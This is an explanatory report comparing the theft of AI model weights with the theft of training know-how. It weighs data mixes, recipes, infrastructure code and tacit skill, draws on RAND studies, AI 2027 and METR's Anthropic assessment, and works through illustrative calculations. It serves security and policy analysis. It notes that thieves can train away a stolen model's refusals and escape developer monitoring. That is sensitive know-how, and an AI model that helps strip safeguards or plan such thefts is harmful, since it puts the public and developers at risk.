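# Theft of AI training code, data pipelines and research know-how compared with theft of model weights

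## What can be stolen from an AI developer

Thieves can steal two kinds of things from a company that builds advanced AI models. One is the finished model, a file of learned numbers called weights. The other is know-how, which includes the code, data procedures, experiment records, staff skills and everything else used to produce models except hardware and raw data. A thief who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model as it stands. Stolen know-how doesn't include a working model, but it may enable the thief to build one or improve one already in training. Protection costs money and slows research, so companies and governments have to decide which to guard more heavily.

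Few developers publish enough to show what a full set of know-how looks like. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this lack of public information is the main gap in the evidence on how AI systems are developed. The clearest inventory is in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which describes six models released in November 2026 by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team released nearly everything, including training data, code and logs. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, or learned numbers, and came first or second on most of the team's coding and agent tests against four other open models of the same period. Larger organisations build the strongest closed models, which are better, so the K2 figures are best read as a minimum for what a frontier company holds.

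### From raw text to a working product

Developers start by collecting text, images and other material. They remove duplicates and harmful content, and increasingly use existing models to write new training text. The data pipeline is the software and procedures for collecting, filtering, labelling and generating this data. The K2 pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the team call them the part of model development "that open releases most rarely disclose".

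The developer then chooses a data mix from the prepared stock, meaning the proportions and selection rules for combining sources. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, the Allen Institute for AI trained on a mix of 6 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. To find a good mix, the K2 Team compared three candidates, training 33 small models for each and extrapolating the test scores to full size. The result of these 99 training runs can be written down as seven percentages. The web-heavy candidate did best, with 36.8 per cent of its tokens from web text and only 4.1 per cent from instruction-style data.

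Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model practises predicting the next token, and after each batch of examples the training software adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections in the model's network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Besides the weights, it leaves behind checkpoints (copies saved along the way), logs and a training recipe, which is the full set of choices behind the run, including architecture, data mix, settings, order of stages and fixes for failures.

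Some of those choices take up very little space. The main numerical settings for pretraining the largest K2 model fill two rows of a table. One of them is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. The team first planned to use about 67 million tokens, following the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They halved that figure after trials on small models mostly favoured the smaller batch, though at one of the three model sizes the advantage disappeared on text held back from training. A thief who copied the setting would learn what the team chose, but not why they chose it or what doubts remained.

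Infrastructure code, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, is bulkier. It divides the model among chips, saves progress and restarts the run when hardware fails. It also isn't tied to any one model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it also published three pieces of training infrastructure, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

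Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one. For their largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist models in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. They merged the five into one model, then trained it on worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. This stage leaves the developer with practice environments, automatic graders and demonstration data. It needs less computing power than pretraining but much more labour, and since January 2025 a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

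Deployment adds the software that serves the model to users, often with scaffolding, the extra code that lets a model plan and use tools. It also exposes the model's answers, which can be used to pass its abilities to another model. This technique, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another and requires neither the weights nor the training recipe. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation spreads existing capability without directly advancing the frontier. It can also be legitimate, so a rival may catch up quickly without having stolen anything. The K2 Team, for example, generated much of their synthetic text with GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI had released to the public.

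### Size, location and access

The assets differ enormously in bulk. The sizes below come mostly from open releases, and the locations describe usual practice.

| Asset | Rough size | Where it sits | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 758 GB for the largest model in *K2-Horizon*; 1.56 TB for Kimi K3 | Training and serving clusters | Many staff use the model; few need to copy the file |
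| Training recipe | A few lines to many pages | Configuration files, documents, memory | The research and engineering teams behind a run |
| Data mix | Seven percentages at its simplest | Configuration files, documents, memory | The data team and whoever launches the run |
| Data pipeline | Ten code repositories in *K2-Horizon*, plus terabytes of output | Code repositories and data storage | 11 core contributors for pretraining data, 30 for post-training data |
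| Infrastructure code | Tens of thousands of lines or more | Code repositories and engineers' machines | 13 core contributors for pretraining methods and infrastructure |
| Tacit knowledge | No file | People | Those who have done the work |

The contributor counts are for K2, and several people appear on more than one list. They show that a small group can know how to carry out a whole stage, at least at a university laboratory.

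Model weights are large, but their size depends partly on how the developer chooses to store them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives a size of 1.56 TB for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. That model has more than seven times as many parameters as the largest K2 model, but its file is only twice as big because Moonshot stores each number in about half a byte, while the K2 Team use two bytes. A model's architecture takes far less space to describe. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page does so in a short table, which lists 93 layers and 896 specialist sub-networks, 16 of which handle any given token.

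The size of a theft of secrets depends on what is counted. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares a theft of 2 TB of weights with a theft of 1 KB of secrets in a month. It describes the second as about a million times smaller, but its figures make it two billion times smaller. The kilobyte is a modelling assumption, one tenth of the ten most valuable kilobytes of text a company produced that month. It is a reasonable size for a data mix or a single idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines. A pipeline of that length would take up a megabyte or more, which is still trivial to store but too much to recite from memory.

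Access is harder to pin down, since no leading company publishes a count. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American developer had broad access to its algorithmic insights, and that the same number worked with model weights day to day. The two groups need different kinds of access. RAND, the American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most people who use weights never need to read the whole file, so a company can put an interface in front of it that resists copying. Researchers and engineers who improve an architecture, however, have to know what it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), put the number of people with access to the most important secrets across the leading laboratories in the thousands, but guessed that only dozens at any one laboratory need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough.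 If he is right, much of the exposure comes from companies sharing secrets more widely than the work requires, which they could change.

Tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but have not written down, is not in any repository. An episode from the K2 training run gives some idea of it. Near step 199,555, the loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from the latest checkpoint repeatedly led to the same failure at almost the same step, until the run went back to step 196,000. More trouble followed later in the run, and the software resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rewind got past the problem. The K2 Team deliberately set no automatic limit on such loops because they want an engineer to look at the failure and decide how far to go back. A thief with the code would have the monitoring and restart tools but not the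 engineer's sense of how far to rewind, and the published account conveys only part of that.

### RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, define algorithmic insights as techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They sort them into three classes:

- Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. An example is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.
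- Post-training insights raise the abilities of a model that already exists, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does by training a model on people's preferences between answers.
- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

The categories overlap. The study's main text classes distillation as an inference technique, but its appendix classes it as a training-time data strategy. Scaffolding's category also changes between the two. This matters little for theft, since a thief has no reason to steal from only one category.

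The six properties that the same study assigns to an insight are more useful for comparing thefts. Four concern how hard the insight is to protect. Size is the amount of information a thief must carry, from a sentence to a codebase. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. Medium is the form it takes, whether document, source code, weights or tacit knowledge, and one recipe may exist in several forms at once. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. Rivals could readily notice the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. The other two properties concern the insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how well it works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it keeps its value, which can be weeks or years, before others find it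 independently or something better replaces it.

Bulkier information is easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size. Participants in their workshop of 20 experts thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This is expert judgement with no measurement behind it, but the K2 data mix is consistent with it, since the mix took 99 training runs to find and can be written as seven numbers.

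The definition excludes weights, computing power, raw datasets and machine-learning knowledge that is already public. Know-how is the broader term because it includes the whole data pipeline as working software, as well as infrastructure code and records of experiments. The distinction between a dataset and its pipeline matters because someone who has a pipeline that can regenerate the data, and the computing power to run it, doesn't need the dataset. For example, the K2 Team released their pretraining data as files, but for the later stages they direct users to pipelines of this kind.

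### How the question arose

RAND's 2024 study focused on protecting model weights because they contain the results of everything a developer has spent on computing, data and algorithms, and because they looked defensible, as large files that few people need to read in full. The study acknowledged that architecture, training data and source code also need protecting, but set them aside. Its focus therefore reflected what a company could realistically guard as well as what a thief would most want, and is not simply a ranking of value.

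In the same year, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that study as the best public resource on weight security, but his *Situational Awareness* named two assets to protect, weights and "algorithmic secrets". He called protection of the secrets "vastly underrated" and argued that it was needed years before equally strict protection of weights. In April 2025 Dean split RAND's scale of security levels in two, one for weights and one for secrets. On 20 July 2026 RAND published a separate study on protecting secrets, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They describe what protecting an insight would take, but they do not estimate the damage from losing one, and they leave each company to judge which insights deserve the expense. Aschenbrenner's claim therefore still needs testing.

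Each kind of theft can be judged by its proliferation impact and its detectability. Proliferation impact is how many actors gain advanced capability they did not have, how close it brings them to the frontier, and how long the gain lasts. It depends on the recipient as well as on what is stolen, since a training recipe is of little use without chips and engineers. Detectability is how likely the owner is to learn of the theft, and how soon. If a company finds out only when a rival releases a suspiciously similar product, it is too late to stop the material from spreading.

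## What a thief gains from weights and from know-how

Stolen weights give a thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can fine-tune the model (train it a little further for some purpose) and profit from it without doing any research. A stolen training method takes longer to become useful, but it gives what they call a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply it to one model after another and adapt it to different hardware. They therefore consider certain insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

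A thief needs computing power, data and engineering talent to benefit fully from stolen know-how. A thief without these could still sell it to someone better equipped, or use part of it to fix one weakness in an existing system. For example, a developer that stole reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would not have gained a new model, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable.

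### The arguments for secrets and for weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put no figure on the advantage, but Aschenbrenner did in 2024. He estimated that better methods make computing roughly three times as efficient each year, with further gains from post-training and tools. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they kept their secrets, and argued that over such a lead the secrets could easily be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold. In his view, the United States was imposing that handicap at great expense while its laboratories leaked secrets worth just as much.

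His other argument is that a rival without the right training methods would be stuck however many chips it bought. He thought developers would soon run short of text to train on, and that getting past this "data wall" would take new methods in reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The leading laboratories were then developing such methods and no longer publishing them.

Aschenbrenner ranked weights lower only for the time being. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China, but that stealing a model that could carry out AI research might wipe out the American lead. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, leaked secrets are likewise the worst case in early 2025. Stolen weights become the larger danger once the leading American company has a model that makes its research on methods 50 per cent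 faster, because they could speed up Chinese research by nearly as much. Chinese spies in the story steal secrets all the time but expect perhaps one chance at the weights, since the company would notice and tighten its security, so they must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee finds several motives for theft weak. A thief could not make money by selling public access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The thief would also learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee sees more sense in stealing weights to misuse a model without its safety restrictions, to sell it to another government, or to obtain an unreleased model that speeds up research. An activist might also steal a model to publish it. Banerjee wrote the list quickly as an overview of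 threats, so it is useful for its reasoning but is not evidence of what thieves do.

### An illustration in numbers

A small calculation, in which all the figures are illustrative, shows where these arguments differ. It uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

If methods improve g-fold a year and the thief's methods are L years behind the victim's, stealing a complete recipe multiplies the thief's effective compute by g^L. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put g at about 3, and the table also shows a faster rate.

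| Thief's lag in methods | Gain if g = 3 | Gain if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |

The gain depends more on how far behind the thief is than on the rate of progress. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, stolen secrets give a tenfold gain to a thief who is two years behind and a hundredfold gain to one who is four years behind. Dean, writing ten months later, assumed that China was about six months behind, which at the same rate reduces the gain to a factor of 1.8. Even at g = 6, the thief would have to be about 15 months behind for a complete recipe to be worth a tenfold increase in computing power. Aschenbrenner's large numbers therefore depend on a long American lead, which he expected but did not claim to have observed.

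The calculation is different for weights, because a trained model is a product of the victim's computing power as well as its methods. Suppose the stolen model has k times the effective compute of the thief's best model, and the thief's own effective compute grows h-fold a year. The thief's own models catch up after ln k / ln h years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Multiplying this by a threefold yearly improvement in methods gives h = 15, so a stolen model ten times ahead would keep its lead for about 10 months. If export controls held the thief's supply of chips constant, h would fall to 3 and the lead would last about 25 months.

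With h = 15, a developer six months behind in both chips and methods would trail the victim's model by a factor of about 3.9. Stealing the weights closes that gap at once. Stealing the recipe gives a factor of 1.7, equal to about ten weeks of the thief's normal growth, and the thief must still pay for a training run and wait for it to finish. The immediate gain from weights is larger for a thief short of chips. If the thief's methods are six months behind and it has a tenth of the victim's training compute, k rises to about 17, and the thief would need just over a year of normal growth to catch up.

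### How long the gain lasts

A recipe goes out of date as well. A thief six months behind would have developed equally good methods in six months anyway. If it follows the stolen recipe without improving it, its advantage shrinks from the first day and is gone after six months, or L years in the general case. Since pretraining alone takes weeks or months, a six-month advantage might cover one or two models, far fewer than the several generations Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have in mind.

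The thief can extend the advantage by building on what it stole. As long as its researchers improve the stolen recipe as fast as the victim would, they stay six months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. That pace is hard to keep up, because a follower moves quickly partly by seeing from the leader's products which ideas work, and it loses that help when it draws level. If a thief that used to match the victim's threefold improvement each year manages only a twofold improvement once it has nobody to follow, the advantage from a six-month theft runs out after about 16 months. How long the advantage lasts depends largely on whether the thief's staff understand why the victim made its choices.

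Continued access also preserves the gain. A thief who keeps receiving month-old secrets trails by one month instead of six, which at g = 3 is worth a factor of about 1.6. Dean's forecast treats theft of secrets as a monthly flow and assumes that about five staff with broad access at the leading American company were passing on secrets at the end of 2024. To preserve the gain from weights, a thief would have to steal each new model.

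The word "generative" therefore fits a thief who can continue the research or keep a source inside the company, but not a developer who steals once and only copies. In their example of human feedback, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the benefit would have compounded over every later generation of models. The technique would have stayed useful, but the thief's advantage would have ended once its inventors published it and every competitor could use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this by listing shelf life among the properties of an insight, but they do not apply it to the example. The technique also improves each new model, but the gains build on one another only if the thief uses it to make further discoveries.

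The calculation also understates the value of stolen weights, because it leaves out their use in building later models. A thief can use a stolen model to generate training data or distil its abilities into a successor, without the usage limits and account checks a customer faces. Some of the benefit therefore remains after the thief's own models have overtaken the stolen one.

The estimate for recipes could be too high or too low. The factor g^L assumes that the thief gets everything and can make all of it work on its own chips, but a real theft may yield only a few of many ideas. Effective compute is also a poor measure of a breakthrough that no number of chips can replace, the kind Aschenbrenner expected at the data wall. The relevant lag for such an idea is the time the thief would have needed to find it alone, which could be far longer than its general lag. Estimating that time requires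 historical evidence of how quickly rivals rediscover important ideas.

### Four kinds of thief

The comparison so far applies to a thief that is a developer with its own chips. Most people who might want an advanced model have no such chips, and this changes the comparison more than any plausible value of g.

| Thief | What weights bring | What know-how brings | More useful theft |
|---|---|---|---|
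| Rival state with large computing power | A frontier model at once, overtaken by its own models in about a year on the figures above | More from every chip, for as long as it continues the research or keeps a source | Know-how over the long run; weights once models do much of the research |
| AI company | A teacher for its own models, but a risky product to sell | Improvements to models it is already training | Know-how |
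| Criminal group | A model without restrictions, or something to sell | Little it can use; perhaps a buyer | Weights |
| Lone actor | A model without restrictions, if it can find the hardware | Cheap techniques for improving free models | Weights |

A state needs a serious AI programme to make much use of stolen know-how. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American companies, but the secrets are of little use because Russia has no notable AI project. Russia also tries to steal the weights, and fails. A government in that position would prefer weights to know-how, as a criminal group would, though it has far more money and better spies.

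Stolen know-how is especially useful to a company that already trains large models. Such a company has the chips, the data and people who can judge whether a new method is worth trying, so it can use a stolen idea in a training run it was already planning. Stolen weights are harder for it to use. Banerjee's point about costs applies less to a large company, which may have plenty of chips, but if the company served a stolen model to the public, the owner could examine it. The safest use would be private, as a source of training data or as a research assistant.

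Criminals could try to sell stolen weights or know-how. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more for a stolen model but doubts it, partly because free open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier. Know-how may be even harder to sell to a stranger. A buyer can test a model in an afternoon by giving it difficult tasks, but has to train a model to test a training recipe. The seller also may not understand the material well enough to answer the buyer's questions.

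Misuse by small actors depends on stolen weights because the victim has already paid for the training, whereas someone with only the recipe would have to pay for all of it. Running one copy of a model takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. A file as large as those in the previous section won't fit on a home computer's graphics card, but a small group could plausibly buy or rent enough data-centre chips to run it.

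A thief who has the weights is also free of the developer's control. While a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. None of these controls work on a stolen copy, and Banerjee notes that the thief can train away the model's own refusals. Although Aschenbrenner emphasizes secrets, he too discussed terrorists and rogue states when writing about the theft of weights.

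Anyone can already download a capable open-weight model and train away its refusals, so a small actor who steals weights gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. That difference matters most for dangerous abilities that free models still lack, and it disappears as they improve. Free models also make some know-how useful to people who could never train a model from scratch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference insights, which take few resources to apply and could let a small team, or even one person, get more out of a public model without stealing any weights.

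A thief may also pass the material on, and more people could then use stolen weights than stolen know-how. If an activist publishes stolen weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall it. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish them because doing so would reveal the theft and harm it diplomatically. A published training recipe would reach just as many readers, but only the few organisations able to train large models could act on it, and they are already the closest to the frontier.

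### What weights reveal about the recipe

Stealing the weights also yields some know-how. A weight file consists of tensors (blocks of numbers) whose sizes and order reflect how the model's layers fit together. One participant in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* pointed out that the tensors often have informative names as well. If the file did not identify the simple mathematical function that the model applies within each layer, a thief could try the standard ones until the model worked.

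Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little more from the weights than the model's architecture. The weights contain no readable account of the data mix, the order of the training stages or the failed experiments, and these are the parts of the recipe that cost the most to work out. Some developers already publish their architecture, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3, so it is likely to be among the less valuable parts of the recipe.

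An important exception arises when a company trains a model on its own research documents. The model may be able to repeat what is in them, so someone who steals the weights could get the secrets by asking. A reader of Banerjee's post objected that current models probably never saw such material in training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless include controls on using algorithmic insights as training data at the second of their five security levels. The risk would grow if companies moved to models that learn continuously from internal work. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical model of roughly this sort, which the company retrains every day.

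A thief who steals the weights may also have more know-how than the file itself reveals. Banerjee remarks that a thief able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already. A state with both can study a working model alongside the instructions for making it, so it has fewer problems to solve than the calculation above assumed.

### A stolen model as a researcher

Aschenbrenner most feared that a rival might steal a model capable of automating AI research and use it to recreate the know-how the rival lacked. No such model existed in 2024. Evidence from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shows how far AI models have advanced since then. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the company in 2026 with access to staff and internal data.

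Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress on a combined index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. A thief who took Anthropic's best internal model would gain a powerful assistant but would still need good researchers to direct it.

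Dean forecast that by December 2026 the leading company's research on methods would run twice as fast as it would without AI help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), judges METR's result to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The point at which *AI 2027* predicted that weights would become more important than secrets may therefore have arrived, at least for a thief able to use the weights.

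Suppose, extending the earlier illustration, that a stolen model makes such a thief's work on methods 50% faster. In a year the thief makes 18 months of progress, and the extra six months equal what a complete recipe would have given a developer six months behind. A model that doubled the pace would provide the same gain in six months. But the victim has the same model, and probably a better one, and keeps advancing while the thief recreates the know-how the victim had on the day of the theft.

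The thief would also need computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who is on METR's staff but took no part in the assessment, examines what METR's estimate implies. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so to double the overall pace, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and experiments. If the two count equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of each, so effective labour must increase by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that effective labour must increase about tenfold, a figure she calls very uncertain.

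Her formula implies that a shortage of chips would severely limit a thief's progress. Suppose the thief has as many researchers as Anthropic, gets the full tenfold boost from the stolen model, and has a tenth of the computing power for experiments. The formula multiplies 10 by 0.1 and takes the square root, which gives 1, so the thief's methods would improve only as fast as Anthropic's did before AI began to help. Even this estimate is too high, because running many copies of the model takes chips away from experiments.

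A single stolen model would also help the thief less over time. Cotra argues that Anthropic has to keep increasing the boost from AI just to hold its new pace, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. A thief with one fixed model can't increase the boost until it has trained a successor, although a thief far behind the frontier has more easy discoveries left to make. In Dean's forecast, the thief also falls further behind. Two months after stealing the American company's model, the Chinese project has a research speed-up of 4, against the American 5. By the end of the year the speed-ups are 200 and 1,000, a gap partly caused by American sabotage. These figures are assumptions in a scenario and cannot confirm the argument, but they show that even forecasters who feared the theft of weights did not expect one stolen model to let a rival keep up for long.

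By speeding up research, AI makes a stolen recipe more valuable as well as stolen weights, because each month of lag now contains more progress. If g was 3 before the acceleration, and methods now improve at two and a half times the old pace, six months of Anthropic's progress on methods would multiply a thief's effective compute by about 4 instead of 1.7. Rivals without equally good research models would also fall further behind, which would make the recipe more valuable still.

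Anthropic's conduct suggests that it values even fragments of know-how. It had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the deletions included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks. Companies have many reasons to keep such information private, and outsiders cannot check whether the stated reason was the real one. But if it was, Anthropic believes that a capable rival could benefit from learning how its research is going, even without seeing its code or weights.

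## How much of AI progress comes from know-how

How much a lagging rival would gain from stolen know-how depends on how fast methods improve. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and usually express it as a saving in computing power. They fit a curve to the scores, release dates and training computing power of many models to estimate how much less computing power a later developer needs to reach the same score. If a model took 100 units of computing power to train and a developer could match it a year later with 33, methods have become about three times as efficient.

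### Estimates from past models

RAND's figure of a threefold gain each year comes from work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the loss of each model on standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. In simplified form it is

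L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let N and D grow in value with the date of publication, so that a parameter or a token counted for more in 2023 than in 2012. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying the two gains together gives the gain in effective compute.

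The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by testing how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computing power needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total saving of about 22,000-fold, though Ho and colleagues warn that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same period, the computing power used for training grew about a million-fold. They attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to this growth and the other 5 to 40 per cent to better methods.

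These figures stop in 2023 and leave out post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers later models and includes post-training. It uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It isolates the effect of extra computing power by comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. It estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

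The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The conversion from capability to computing power is based on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The method also counts only the computing power used in training. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which use more computing power to answer each question, so part of the apparent saving is computing power moved from training to use.

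### The innovations behind the gains

Fitting a curve gives a rate of progress but doesn't identify the ideas responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those ideas by replacing components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

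The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate savings gives a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, the type of network that preceded the transformer, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. A thief who steals a list of improvements therefore can't expect to get the product of the gains the victim recorded for each, especially if the thief's own recipe already solves some of the same problems.

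Even after adding published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a saving of less than 100 times in small models. They traced most of the difference from 22,000 to two changes that save more as training runs get larger:

- The transformer replaced the LSTM. In their experiments the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, about 10^22 operations, the saving was 352 times.
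- Developers changed how they divided computing power between model size and training data. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others had favoured making models larger. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" paper showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which saved a factor of 3.7 at the same 2023 scale but very little in small models.

The remaining innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total saving to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. The two changes account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

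The exact multipliers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation, and small errors in the slope would change them greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up transformers but very little time on LSTMs, which may make the older design look worse than it is. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated a similar saving from the Chinchilla correction, which can be stated in one sentence: a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

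### A thief with little computing power

If a method's value depends on scale, a stolen recipe is worth less to a thief with fewer chips, whereas stolen weights don't lose value in this way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that innovations that make training thousands of times more efficient at 2023 scale may make it only about 20 times more efficient in a run of 10^16 operations.

How much this matters depends on how much less compute the thief has. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a network design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a thief with a tenth of the larger budget would still save a factor of about 3.1, and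 one with a thousandth would save about 1.8. On these numbers, a rival company or a state programme would lose little of the benefit, while a small group would lose most of it.

Davidson also explains why a company's own figures may overstate what a thief would gain. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to train its 2025 model and 3 × 10^25 to train its 2026 model, and calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the 2026 model. It would record a gain of about 3.3 times. But if it tried the new methods with only 10^25 operations, it might find that they matched what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. A thief limited to the smaller scale should expect the lower figure. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations at the larger scale.

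A method that helps greatly in large training runs may look useless or even harmful in small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. A thief who can afford only small tests might therefore discard a valuable stolen method after seeing no benefit. The victim's records of large experiments show which methods worked at that scale, so they could be worth more than the code to a rival that can pay for one large run but not for several failed ones.

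### The share that comes from data

Better training data and better algorithms can both reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and Ho and colleagues' 2024 method couldn't separate the two effects. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated them by training small models with different combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

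The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so a thief who took only the data pipeline could use it with a different architecture and still get most of the benefit. The thief would have more to take than a rule about model size, because the pipeline consists of working software. It may also be useful only with access to similar raw data.

Patel and Han doubt that the split would be the same at the frontier. Careful filtering helps small models, which have little capacity, but large models need so much text that strict filtering can force a developer to repeat the same material too often. They tested models on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and some recent filters select text that is predicted to improve a model's performance, so the comparison may favour new data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better datasets gave at most about a threefold gain, though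 they call that estimate highly uncertain. Neither group measured what synthetic data adds, which is a serious gap because developers now rely on it heavily.

Expressed as yearly rates, the central estimates differ by more than a factor of three.

| Source | Period | Basis | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss of about 231 models | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
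| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small models, public recipes and data | 1.9 times |

The last figure assumes that the gains from data and recipes multiply, which gives a total of about 44 times over six years. Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. The highest estimate includes post-training, while the lowest covers only small-scale pretraining.

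### Anthropic's figures for 2026

None of these estimates covers the models of late 2026. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to OpenAI's release of its own figures the month before and to its proposal that developers use loss to decide when to slow down.

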